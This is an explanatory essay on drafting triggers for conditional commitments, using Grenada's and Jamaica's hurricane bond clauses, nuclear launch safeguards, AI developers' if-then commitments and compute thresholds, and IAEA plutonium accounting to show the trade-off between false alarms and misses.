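# How to write a trigger for a commitment: avoiding false alarms without missing the real event

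## What a trigger is and why its two errors conflict

A trigger is the condition in a commitment that, once met, requires a stated action. Bond contracts, insurance policies, arms-control agreements and the safety policies of AI companies all contain triggers. A government may postpone its debt payments if a bad enough hurricane strikes. Sanctions may return if a state breaks its side of a nuclear agreement. An AI company may have to tighten its security before it releases a model with a certain dangerous ability. In each case, one party promises to do or accept something burdensome if a condition is met, which may never happen, and another party relies on the wording of that condition.

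The wording can fail in two ways. It can set off a burdensome action when nothing has happened to justify it, or fail to set off the action when the event happens. Drafting is difficult mostly because the easy fix for either failure makes the other more likely.

### The parts of a trigger

Grenada, a small Caribbean island state, has a trigger that has been used once. Hurricane Ivan in 2004 cost the country about twice its annual output, and two debt restructurings followed within a decade. In the second, in 2015, Grenada insisted on a hurricane clause that would let it postpone bond payments after a severe storm. Hurricane Beryl struck on 1 July 2024. In August, as Insurance Journal (2024) reported, the finance ministry told the holders of a $112 million international bond that it would not make the next two payments, which totaled just over $12.5 million. No country had used such a clause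 before.

The *underlying event* that both sides cared about was damage so serious that a small government could not repair it and service its debts at the same time. A bond can't use that event directly, so it needs an *indicator*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the event. According to Climate Home News' *In a world first, Grenada activates debt pause after Hurricane Beryl destruction*, choosing the indicator was one of the main difficulties of the negotiations, with wind speed and economic loss both under consideration. The parties settled on the loss calculated under Grenada's policy with the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility (CCRIF), a regional fund that insures governments. The *threshold* is the value of the indicator at which the trigger fires. In this bond, a modelled loss above $15 million lets Grenada defer one payment, and a loss above $30 million lets it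 defer two. The modelled loss from Beryl was above $30 million.

The *measurement procedure* turns the storm into a number. CCRIF enters the storm's intensity into a loss model that the insurer and the government agreed on beforehand. After Beryl, CCRIF (2024) reported that the final model runs estimated government losses above the policy's payout threshold for Grenada, Tobago, and St Vincent and the Grenadines, and below it for Trinidad. CCRIF is therefore also the *decider*, since neither the government nor the bondholders judge whether the storm was bad enough for a payout.

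A *deadline* keeps bondholders from waiting years to learn whether the government will make a claim. *Indicative Heads of Terms for Extendible Hurricane Bonds* (2018), a draft of model wording from the International Capital Market Association, gives the government a set number of weeks after the insurer's statement to deliver its claim and the insurer's written report of the modelled loss. The draft leaves the number blank for the parties to fill in. The last part is the *consequence*, which in Grenada's case is postponement. The deferred money is added to later payments until 2030, and the missed payment does not count as a default. The government has to request the postponement, so Grenada can still pay on time if it prefers, but the bondholders must accept the delay if it asks.

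### False alarms and misses

Modelled loss is only a proxy for damage, and the two will sometimes differ. The trigger can fire when the underlying event has not happened, which is a *false alarm*, or fail to fire when it has, which is a *miss*. These terms come from signal detection theory, the study of decisions people make on noisy evidence. NYU's *Signal Detection Theory* explains it with a doctor who looks for a tumour in a CT scan. The tumour is either there or not, and the doctor says yes or no, so there are four possible outcomes.

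The same table works for storms. Suppose twenty storms strike Grenada, ten of them do serious damage, and the threshold is $15 million. The counts below are invented.

| | Storm did serious damage | Storm did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Modelled loss above $15 million (trigger fires)** | Hit: 8 | False alarm: 3 |
| **Modelled loss below $15 million (trigger does not fire)** | Miss: 2 | Correct rejection: 7 |

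Bondholders who dislike the three false alarms might ask for a threshold of $30 million. Two of those three storms would then fall below the threshold, but so would three of the damaging storms, because the model put their losses between $15 million and $30 million. False alarms would drop from three to one, and misses would rise from two to five. Lowering the threshold does the reverse, and a threshold of zero would miss nothing but fire for every storm that registered any loss. This trade-off is unavoidable as long as damaging and harmless storms overlap on the scale, because moving the threshold reclassifies every storm it passes, damaging or harmless.

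Improving the indicator, unlike moving the threshold, can reduce both errors at once. Suppose CCRIF refines its model to distinguish better between a storm that crosses a town and one that crosses forest. The modelled losses rise for the damaging storms and fall for the harmless ones, and with the threshold still at $15 million, there might be one miss and one false alarm. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses "discriminability" for how well the evidence separates two states of the world, and "response bias" for how cautiously the decision maker sets the criterion. The complaint that a real trigger "goes off too easily" can be about either, and a drafter who responds to a bad indicator by raising the threshold will cause more misses.

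The best threshold depends on how common the event is and how much harm each error does, and working it out takes some arithmetic. The two errors also hurt different people. In Grenada, a false alarm delays payments to the bondholders, while a miss leaves the government paying them when it has a hospital to rebuild. When the two sides negotiate the threshold, they are therefore deciding who bears the mistakes. If they can find a better indicator, it can leave both of them better off.

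### Always and never

The conflict is sharpest when neither error is tolerable. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, named the nuclear version the "always/never" dilemma. As Lewis and Tertrais (2019) summarise it in *Pressing the Button*, nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch otherwise.

In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, Feaver (2017) explained why a country needs its nuclear weapons both to work when ordered and never to detonate by accident. If an adversary believes that a well-designed first strike would leave the arsenal unusable, it has a strong reason to strike first, and early. The United States therefore spends enormous sums on communications meant to survive an attack. But a single accidental detonation might start an escalation that threatens civilisation, so the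 weapons also carry locks. Permissive action links keep a weapon inert until someone enters the right code. Sensors inside the warhead block detonation unless the warhead goes through the exact sequence of spin, gravity and change in altitude that an intended use would produce.

These measures can conflict. If a president hands launch authority down to commanders in the field, a strike on the capital no longer disarms the country, but a confused officer is more likely to use a weapon without permission. A coded lock protects against that officer, but if the code cannot get through during an attack, the weapon may be useless when the order is genuine. Feaver adds a less obvious effect, the "paradox of control". The more tightly superiors restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to invent work-arounds, which their superiors may not know about. A measure meant to serve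 "never" can therefore undermine it. Feaver sees no single optimal balance. He most favours reforms that give leaders more time to assess a warning, provided the arsenal stays usable. In the table's terms, adding time to check is more like improving the indicator than moving the threshold.

False alarms about missile attacks are well documented. On 9 November 1979, the screens of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attack, showed a massive Soviet launch, of 1,400 missiles according to a National Security Archive collection. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. The GAO, the US government's auditor, attributed the error to test data that had entered the live warning system. How the data got there is less clear. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*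 (2012) describes software that simulated an attack, and notes that NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be replicated.

A second source of evidence exposed the error. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, recounts that the warning centre contacted its radar sites and learned that the radars had not detected an attack. After more false alerts in 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that another malfunction might well produce another false alert, and that "human safeguards" would keep it from doing irreversible harm. Those safeguards had worked in 1979, though perhaps in easy conditions. The Union of Concerned Scientists attributes part of the early scepticism to low tension between the two powers, although the National Security Archive describes relations as already strained.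 The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same kind of alarm during a serious crisis, or at the moment of a Soviet missile test, could have gone much further.

The nuclear analogy is incomplete, however, because a written trigger must detect the event itself. In Feaver's dilemma, the president and the president's advisers decide whether an attack is really under way, and the machinery has to recognise a valid order. Codes are good at that because the people who build the system also issue the codes. No equivalent code identifies a hurricane or a dangerous AI capability. A written trigger is most like the warning network of 1979, and a rule that read "if the screens show a mass attack, launch" would have fired on that day's false alarm.

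The Soviet Union came closest to writing such a rule. Its Perimeter system could launch a semi-automatic strike under specified conditions, such as nuclear explosions combined with a loss of contact with the leadership. But a small crew in a bunker still had to act, and Lewis and Tertrais stress that somebody must first switch the system on. Feaver told the Senate that engineers could have taken people out of the launch sequence decades ago, and that every generation of leaders thought the idea foolhardy. The drafter of a commitment can also keep a person involved by giving the decider some discretion, but the promise then loses some of the certainty that made it worth having.

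### Why anyone commits in advance

The parties could avoid all this by deciding on the day, but one reason to agree on a trigger in advance is speed. Grenada's last debt restructuring took from March 2013 to November 2015. After Hurricane Beryl, CCRIF (2024) promised the insurance money within 14 days of the event, and the Grenada Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Use of CCRIF Payout* records that US$44.04 million arrived on 16 July. The notice to bondholders followed the next month. The parties had argued about what counts as a bad enough storm nine years earlier, when nobody was waiting for relief.

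Another reason is credibility. A promise or a threat changes what other people do only if they expect it to hold. Deterrence, for example, works only while the adversary believes that retaliation would follow even a surprise attack. The reason that matters most for AI is later temptation. When the condition is met, the party that must act often has its strongest reasons not to. A company may have its best model ready and a rival close behind, for example. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) reserves conditional commitments for precautions that are very costly or take long preparation, because a developer can adopt a cheap one as soon as the risk looks plausible. Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, does not expect voluntary commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and he wants regulation to take over.

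Fixing the terms in advance makes a commitment less flexible, because the parties can use only what they know when they write it, and the event may differ in size or kind from what they expected. Grenada's clause postpones at most two payments, however bad the storm, and after Hurricane Beryl the finance ministry's top civil servant called the money received so far "a drop in the bucket". A party can stay flexible by keeping the right to release itself, but then others have little reason to rely on its promise.

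### If-then commitments

For AI, the usual form is the if-then commitment, which Karnofsky set out in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment in September 2024. If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay deployment or further development if necessary. Capability X is the capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire". In his example, the model can advise someone who has a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, well enough to give that person a substantial chance, say above 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that cannot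 store the model this securely should not keep it. Karnofsky, who credits the name to another paper, had worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the first companies published such policies late that year. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about the future can sign the same commitment, because those who think the capability is decades away expect to pay for little more than the tests. In 2024 Karnofsky judged that even the best models were not close to the threshold.

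Grenada's $15 million figure is a *rule*, because its content is fixed in advance. Karnofsky's "substantial chance" is a *standard*, which leaves judgement to whoever applies it. Grenada has a standard too, since the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments, "undertook to consider" weather events that might affect the country's ability to pay, with no number attached. The AI policies of 2024 also tended to use standards. OpenAI's framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" to a would-be weapon maker, and Karnofsky remarks that phrases like this leave a lot of room for interpretation once models become good enough for the answer to matter. Separately, a condition is *verifiable* if someone can prove it to the outsider who must enforce the commitment, which takes more than the parties being able to see it themselves. Anyone on Carriacou, the Grenadian island that Beryl hit hardest,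 could see the damage, but a bondholder abroad had to accept the delay because an insurer had put a figure on that damage. The AI commitments of 2024 had nothing equivalent, since they came from the companies' own policies and third parties had little oversight of them.

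## Choosing something that can be measured and verified

A drafter should describe the underlying event in one plain sentence before asking whether anyone can measure it. Parties sometimes learn only after a disaster that they had different events in mind. One may have meant "a hurricane that does serious damage in Jamaica" and another "a hurricane so costly that Jamaica's savings and credit lines cannot cover it." An indicator that suits one of these events will seem faulty to a party that expected the other.

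The drafter then lists the quantities that might stand in for the event and asks four questions about each. How closely does it follow the event, especially near the point where the decision changes? Who outside the deal can confirm its value? How soon does the value become available? Can anyone who gains or loses from the trigger influence it? For a hurricane, the answers look roughly like this:

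| Candidate indicator | Follows the damage | Who can confirm it | How soon | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed loss | Closely | Loss assessors, who may disagree | Months | Whoever compiles the figures |
| Official declaration of disaster | Loosely | Anyone | Hours or days | The government that makes it |
| Loss from an agreed model | Fairly closely, if the model is good | A modelling firm with agreed inputs | Days or weeks | Hardly anyone, after signing |
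| Storm's track and air pressure | Loosely | Anyone with the weather service's data | Days | Nobody |

No candidate measure is best on every criterion. Indemnity cover, which is insurance that pays for surveyed losses, follows the damage most closely but can't pay until the survey is done. The Philippines chose it in 2022 instead of a bond tied to storm measurements, according to Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024). Some events need several indicators together, as in the World Bank's pandemic bond.

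Before signing, the drafter should test the preferred trigger against past and hypothetical events. In *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, the actuary Xuan You advises actuaries to show buyers how a trigger behaves across plausible storms and where the payout would differ from the economic loss. She expects many new buyers not to know that they are accepting this gap in exchange for a faster payout.

### Observable and verifiable

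A fact that both parties can see is *observable*, but it may not be *verifiable*. The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore made this distinction central to the theory of incomplete contracts, which studies agreements that cannot specify what happens in every situation. The main early papers are Grossman and Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) and Hart and Moore's *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988).

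A fact that both parties can observe may still be useless in a contract if a court can't verify it. Suppose a factory orders a custom part. Making the part well costs the supplier an extra $30 and is worth an extra $50 to the factory, so both would gain if the factory paid a $40 bonus for good work. Engineers on both sides can tell whether the delivered part is good, but a court can't. The factory can then deny that a good part is good, and the supplier can demand the bonus for a bad one. In both cases the judge hears the supplier claim the part is good and the factory claim it is bad, and has to rule the same way. Since the supplier gets the same payment whatever it delivers, it makes the bad part to save $30, and the joint gain of $20 is lost.

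Grossman and Hart concluded that when payment cannot depend on a fact, it matters a great deal who has the right to decide what the contract leaves open. They called this right residual control and tied it to ownership. Similarly, if an outsider cannot establish the fact that a trigger depends on, the drafter can replace it with one that an outsider can establish, or give somebody the power to declare that the condition is met.

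Other economists doubt that the barrier is so firm. In 1988, Moore himself and Rafael Repullo designed procedures that can get the parties to tell the truth. One party reports what it saw, the other may challenge the report, and a set of fines and offers makes lying unprofitable for both. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that such procedures undercut the usual explanation for incomplete contracts. But Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in 2012 that the procedures can fail if each party has even a slight doubt about what the other saw. A drafter who has to allow for courts and for suspicion between the parties is safer with a fact that a third party records.

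A company's engineers and a government's testers might spend a week with a new AI model and agree that it is dangerous. If the company later changes its mind, the testers will need more than a shared impression to show a judge, such as a result from a test procedure that both sides accepted beforehand. A hurricane trigger is easier to verify because a weather service with no stake in the deal publishes the measurements.

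### How Jamaica's bond missed Hurricane Beryl

Jamaica's catastrophe bonds use those measurements. A catastrophe bond is insurance that investors fund in advance. In April 2024, the World Bank (2024) sold $150 million of bonds to 15 investors to insure Jamaica over four hurricane seasons. The investors earn interest, including a risk margin of 7 per cent a year. They get their money back at the end unless a bad enough storm comes first, in which case some or all of the $150 million goes to Jamaica.

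The indicator combines the storm's track with the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. The bond divides the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold. If the storm's track crosses a box while the pressure is at or below that box's threshold, Jamaica receives at least 30 per cent of the money, and more for a stronger storm. Artemis, a trade publication that covers this market, reported that the bond would not pay out for any box at a pressure above 969 millibars.

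Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica on 3 July 2024. At eight that morning, with the storm about 200 km from Kingston, the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Beryl Intermediate Advisory Number 19A* (2024) put its central pressure at 952 millibars. The storm had weakened to 959 millibars by the time it brushed the south coast, according to Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, and the next updates gave 961 and 965. Market sources who plotted the track for Artemis found that Beryl had crossed two of the bond's boxes. One required 950 millibars or lower and the other 940, so the 959 reading missed the easier threshold by 9 millibars. That reading would have met the 960 threshold of a neighbouring box, but the storm's centre did not enter it.

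Accounts differ slightly on how close this was. According to Insurance Journal, Plenum Investments, a Swiss firm that held the bond, counted six boxes, though it too found the pressure too high in all of them. Conor Meenan, in *Hurricane Beryl*, an analysis for the Centre for Disaster Protection, estimates that the bond would have paid at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 km further north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower. Robert Muir-Wood of Moody's told Fortune that the reading was only "one or two millibars too high in one or two zones". Meenan's 10-millibar figure fits the pressure at closest approach. Muir-Wood's would fit if he compared the morning's 952 millibars with the 950 threshold, but he did not give the readings he used.

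The data source also mattered. Artemis understood that the bond used a track file that the Hurricane Center releases almost immediately. Some older bonds waited weeks for a reanalysed track, which sometimes changed the numbers. The quicker file may be a little less accurate, but it gives both sides an early answer that nobody is likely to reopen.

### Whether Beryl was a miss

*Basis risk* is what insurers call the risk that the indicator doesn't match the underlying event. Beryl looked like an obvious case, because the prime minister had declared the whole island a disaster area and the bond paid nothing. Sara Jane Ahmed and Rambarran (2024) called the bond's conditions too "hard and specific" in *World Bank Should Course-Correct for More Flexible Cat Bond Trigger Conditions*, which they wrote for the V20, a group of countries especially exposed to climate change. They objected in particular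 to the grid, because a storm can do damage across the whole island without meeting the threshold in any single box.

Meenan disagrees, and his strongest argument is that storms as costly as Beryl are more common than those the bond was designed to cover. The bond's designers put the chance of any payout at 2.34 per cent a year, or about once in 42 years. Beryl was roughly the fifth most costly storm in 25 years relative to the size of Jamaica's economy, so a storm that costly comes about once in five years. Meenan admits that 25 years is too short a record for a precise estimate, but the difference is large.

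He also points out that Jamaica had other disaster funding available. The government uses savings and credit for frequent storms, insurance for rarer ones, and the bond for the rarest. After Beryl, Jamaica received $26.9 million from CCRIF, the regional insurer that also covers Grenada, and it could have borrowed $207 million from a credit line at the Inter-American Development Bank. Together, these sources and its contingency funds exceeded the $85 million to $200 million that Meenan estimates the storm cost the government.

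This part of the defence is weaker. Most of the available money was a loan, which Jamaica would have had to repay and apparently did not draw. The damage estimate has also risen, from the preliminary total of about $200 million that Meenan used to the national planning institute's $352 million, later cited by the Jamaica Observer. Households and businesses bore some of that, so the government may still have had enough money to cover its own share. The argument about rarity holds up better under the higher estimate. At $352 million, Beryl's cost would be about 1.9 per cent of national output, between the 1.8 per cent of Hurricane Nicole in 2010 and the 2.6 per cent of Hurricane Dean in 2007. Those two storms were about that size and came within three years of each other, which does not suggest that such a loss occurs only once in 42 years.

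The disagreement is about which event the bond was meant to cover. The trigger missed that event if the bond was for serious damage in Jamaica, but it was correct if the bond was only for a disaster that exhausts the layers below. Evidence from before the storm supports the second reading. When the bond was issued, Jamaica's finance minister, Nigel Clarke, said that it was meant for spending after "a direct hit by a high intensity hurricane", and Beryl's centre never crossed the island. Michael Bennett of the World Bank told Fortune that the parameter is the main term of the bond rather than fine print.

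Even so, the indicator is crude near the edge of a box. A track 15 km further north would have raised the payout from zero to $45 million, though the damage probably would not have changed as abruptly.

Ahmed and Rambarran want such bonds to combine hard triggers with "soft" ones, such as a declaration of emergency, and note that the World Bank already does this with one of its credit lines. A lender can accept a soft trigger more easily than a bondholder can, because the borrower has to repay the money, while bondholders would be letting the government that receives their money decide when they lose it. George Richardson, also of the World Bank, told Fortune that bonds which pay more often cost more. But Singh and Wylie (2024), in *World Bank cat bonds ILS market defends payout history*, found that some people in the market thought refining the triggers further could help, although it might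 come at a cost.

### Hurricane Melissa and the 2026 bond

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025. Its central pressure was 892 millibars at landfall and still about 921 when it left the north coast, according to Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2024*. AIR Worldwide, the modelling firm named as the bond's calculation agent, applied the Hurricane Center's figures to the grid and found that Jamaica was due the full $150 million. The World Bank (2025) announced the result on 7 November and said it had been confirmed nine days after landfall. Artemis expected the cash by 1 December. Jamaica's chief fiscal economist said the money went towards restoring power (Evans, 2026, *Jamaica's parametric cat bond payout funded electricity restoration*).

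CCRIF paid faster. The Gleaner's *CCRIF* (2026) reported that it delivered $91.9 million within 14 days. Both payments were small compared with the damage, which one disaster modeller put at between $5 billion and $16 billion. By that estimate, the bond covered between 1 and 3 per cent of the damage.

Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe Bonds Absorb 'Black Swan' Event Dealt by Melissa* (2025) quotes an investor as saying that the payout showed how the bonds can help countries recover. Rambarran replied that it had taken a "black swan" to trigger the bond. His objection matters because almost any indicator would have triggered a payout for Melissa, one of the strongest Atlantic storms on record. The payout showed that the measurement and payment procedure works, but only borderline storms like Beryl can test how well central pressure separates bad storms from tolerable ones.

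Jamaica kept the design and bought more coverage. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes a four-year, $200 million bond, again with 19 boxes, a pressure threshold for each and payouts from 30 to 100 per cent. Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2026* adds that a pressure of 900 millibars or lower in any box could trigger a full payout. The modelled annual chance is 3.86 per cent for any payout and 1.08 per cent for a full payout.

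If each year's chance is the same and independent of the others, the chance of four years without a payout is 0.9614 to the fourth power, or about 85.4 per cent, so the chance of at least one payout is about 15 per cent. The same calculation gives about 4 per cent for a full payout. For the 2024 bond, which had a 2.34 per cent chance of a payout each year, the chance of any payout over four years was about 9 per cent. The new bond looks considerably more likely to pay out, but the World Bank also changed the firm that models the risk, so part of the increase may come from a different model rather than easier thresholds.

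The price did not simply follow Richardson's rule. The margin fell from 7 to 6.75 per cent while the modelled average loss to investors rose from 1.5 to 2.48 per cent a year. Jamaica now pays about $13.5 million a year for cover with an average yearly payout of about $5 million, compared with $10.5 million for an average yearly payout of $2.25 million in 2024. More generous triggers cost more if everything else stays the same, but investor demand also affects the price. Fortune reported that the 2024 bond cost 60 per cent more per dollar of cover than the 2021 bond, partly because reinsurance had become more expensive.

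In return for speed and certainty, Jamaica accepts that it will most likely pay about $54 million over four years and receive nothing. It also gives up any claim based on the damage a storm does. Central pressure does not measure rainfall or show whether the storm crossed a port or a forest, and Jamaica cannot appeal with photographs of ruined crops. Investors cannot dispute the result either, and Plenum listed the lack of uncertainty after a storm among its reasons for buying.

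A better indicator can catch some of the damage that a trigger would otherwise miss. At the request of Barbados, CCRIF recently added wave action to an insurance product for fisheries, because waves and storm surge can wreck boats and harbours even when a storm does not trigger a cyclone payout.

### Training compute as an indicator

AI law has so far relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. As an indicator, it has much the same strengths and weaknesses as air pressure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning.

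The amount of computation used to train a model is easy to estimate. For most language models, it is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. An outsider with access to the records can check the result against the number of chips and how long they ran. A developer can also make the estimate before training starts, so the trigger can fire before a dangerous model exists.

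Compute is a poor guide to danger. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of Meta's total. In DeepSeek's own report, V3 nevertheless scored above the Llama model on most benchmarks. By compute alone, the European presumption therefore covers the weaker model but not the stronger one. These benchmarks don't measure danger directly, but an indicator that ranks general ability this badly is unlikely to rank dangerous ability well. Tests of dangerous capabilities are the obvious alternative, but they have difficulties of their own.

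The relationship between training compute and ability also changes over time. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At eight months per halving, a level of ability that takes 10^25 operations to reach today would take about an eighth of that in two years, so a trigger fixed at 10^25 would begin to miss models with that ability. Meanwhile, larger training budgets push ordinary models over the threshold. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by mid-2025, whereas GPT-4 had probably been the first in 2023. A fixed threshold can therefore produce both more misses and more false alarms. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses while answering, and newer models can often do better on hard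 problems when given more of it.

Both thresholds are law. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the AI Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Both laws also include a way to keep the thresholds from becoming outdated. The Commission can amend its threshold without a new Act, and SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

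The best argument for keeping these thresholds is that they can serve as a first filter. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute should identify models that deserve a closer look, but should not by itself decide which safeguards they need. The European rule comes fairly close to this. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as its capabilities or number of users. A false alarm therefore leads to some extra testing and paperwork, and the Commission can still correct a miss. A promise to stop all development at 10^26 operations would lack both protections, so it would halt a harmless large model and do nothing about a dangerous one trained efficiently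 enough to stay below the threshold.

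## Setting the threshold when measurement is uncertain

The right threshold depends partly on what happens when the trigger fires. A threshold that would halt an AI developer's work should usually be higher than one that only requires more testing, unless missing the real event would be catastrophic. A drafter who can roughly estimate the harm from a false alarm and from a miss can use those estimates to calculate a threshold.

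### The cost rule

Suppose the decider has looked at the evidence and thinks that the underlying event has happened with probability p. Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, each counted as the extra harm compared with the right decision. Firing is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Holding back has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Firing is the cheaper choice when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

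p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the trigger should fire when the probability that the event has happened is above 50 per cent. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent.

The probability p depends on both the accuracy of the test and the *base rate*, which is how common the dangerous capability is among the models tested. Imagine 1,000 AI models, of which 50 have a dangerous capability, and a test that errs 10 per cent of the time in each direction. The test flags 45 of the 50 dangerous models and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Of the 140 flagged models, 45 are dangerous, or 32 per cent. Of the 860 that pass, 5 are dangerous, or 0.6 per cent. Someone who overlooks the base rate may hear that the test is "90 per cent accurate" and expect nine in ten flagged models to be dangerous.

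If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the trigger should fire on a positive result, because 32 per cent is far above 4.8 per cent. It should do so even though about two firings in three will be false. The totals for the 1,000 models, counting each false alarm as 1, show why:

| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Total cost if a miss counts as 20 | Total cost if a miss counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
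| Always fire | 950 | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Fire on a positive test | 95 | 5 | 195 | 100 |
| Never fire | 0 | 50 | 1,000 | 50 |

In the last column, acting on the test is worse than ignoring it, because a positive result raises the probability that a model is dangerous only to 32 per cent, which is too low to justify firing when the errors are equally bad. In the other cost column, the starting probability of 5 per cent is already just above the 4.8 per cent threshold, so without a test the best policy is to treat every model as dangerous. The test is valuable because it spares the 860 models that pass from that treatment. A drafter in this position should make the trigger fire by default if nobody runs the test.

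People often disagree about the base rate, but they may not have to settle the disagreement. With this test and this weighting of false alarms against misses, a positive result justifies firing if the base rate is above about 0.55 per cent, and a negative result justifies holding back if it is below about 31 per cent. Two parties whose estimates both fall between those limits can therefore agree to follow the test, even if one estimate is fifty times the other.

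The harm from each kind of error is harder to estimate. Few parties can put a number on the harm from a miss, and many would refuse to try. They can still use the rule in reverse, to work out how much worse a proposed threshold implies one error is than the other. A party that agrees to act when danger is "more likely than not" is treating a miss as no worse than a false alarm. A company that wants 95 per cent certainty before it acts is treating a false alarm as 19 times worse than a miss, which would be hard to justify for a biological weapon.

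### Repeated tests

A false-alarm rate usually describes a single test, but many commitments call for repeated testing. If a harmless system takes a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate every month, its chance of passing all twelve tests in a year is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or 54 per cent. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore 46 per cent.

To bring the yearly chance of a false alarm back to 5 per cent, the drafter would have to cut the monthly chance to about 0.43 per cent. With the same test, that requires a higher threshold, which misses more real events. If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution and the old threshold caught 95 per cent of real events, the new one catches about 75 per cent of them in any one month. The next month's test may catch an event that lasts, but by then it may be too late to prevent the harm.

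These figures hold only if each month's error is independent of the last. If a harmless model fails because of a fixed quirk in how it answers, it will probably fail every month, while a model without the quirk keeps passing. Repeating the test then adds few new false alarms, but it also can't correct the original one.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have struggled with this arithmetic since the 1970s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian nuclear material to make them. Some of its hardest work is at reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Inspectors there need to detect the removal of enough plutonium for a bomb. The IAEA (2022) uses a "significant quantity" of 8 kg, an amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for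 losses in manufacture.

The indicator is an accounting balance. The operator starts with the amount of plutonium in the plant at the beginning of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out and compares the result with the amount there at the end. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". At a plant that handles liquids and powders, it is rarely zero, even if nobody has taken anything, because every measurement has some error and plutonium sticks to the equipment.

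*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that an expert group advising the IAEA recommended a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, with a false-alarm rate below 5 per cent. If the error in the material balance is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, an alarm threshold of 1.645σ gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of balances when nothing is missing. When an amount L is missing, the results centre on L, and 95 per cent of them are above L − 1.645σ. For all of those to set off the alarm, L must be at least 3.29σ. If L is 8 kg, σ can be at most about 2.4 kg.

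Large plants fall far short of this. For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA expects an error of about 1 per cent of the material in the balance. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year and balances its material accounts annually, σ is 80 kg, and the smallest loss that inspectors can detect with those error rates is 263 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. Marvin Miller of MIT used the same formula and the same 1 per cent error in 1990 and got 246 kg for Japan's Rokkasho plant, according to Lyman's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005). That figure implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes a year.

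At the 8-tonne plant, the annual balance has about a 6 per cent chance of setting off the alarm if 8 kg is missing, compared with 5 per cent if nothing is. An alarm is therefore almost no evidence that one bomb's worth has gone. Lowering the threshold would not help. To catch 95 per cent of 8 kg losses, inspectors would have to raise the alarm unless the books showed a *surplus* of at least 124 kg, and they would raise it in 94 per cent of years when nothing was missing.

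More frequent balances make smaller losses detectable, because less plutonium passes through the plant in each period. With a weekly balance, about 154 kg passes through, σ falls to about 1.5 kg, and the smallest detectable loss is about 5 kg, if the error in measuring what remains inside the plant is ignored. Miller also found that weekly inventories would be frequent enough to detect a sudden loss of 8 kg. But Lyman notes that a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so the operator would have to estimate much of the plutonium while it was still moving through the pipes. More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per check, 52 independent checks would produce at least one false alarm in 93 per cent of years in which the operator diverted nothing. At 1 per cent, which the IAEA now gives as an example of a suitable rate, they would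 still do so in 41 per cent of those years.

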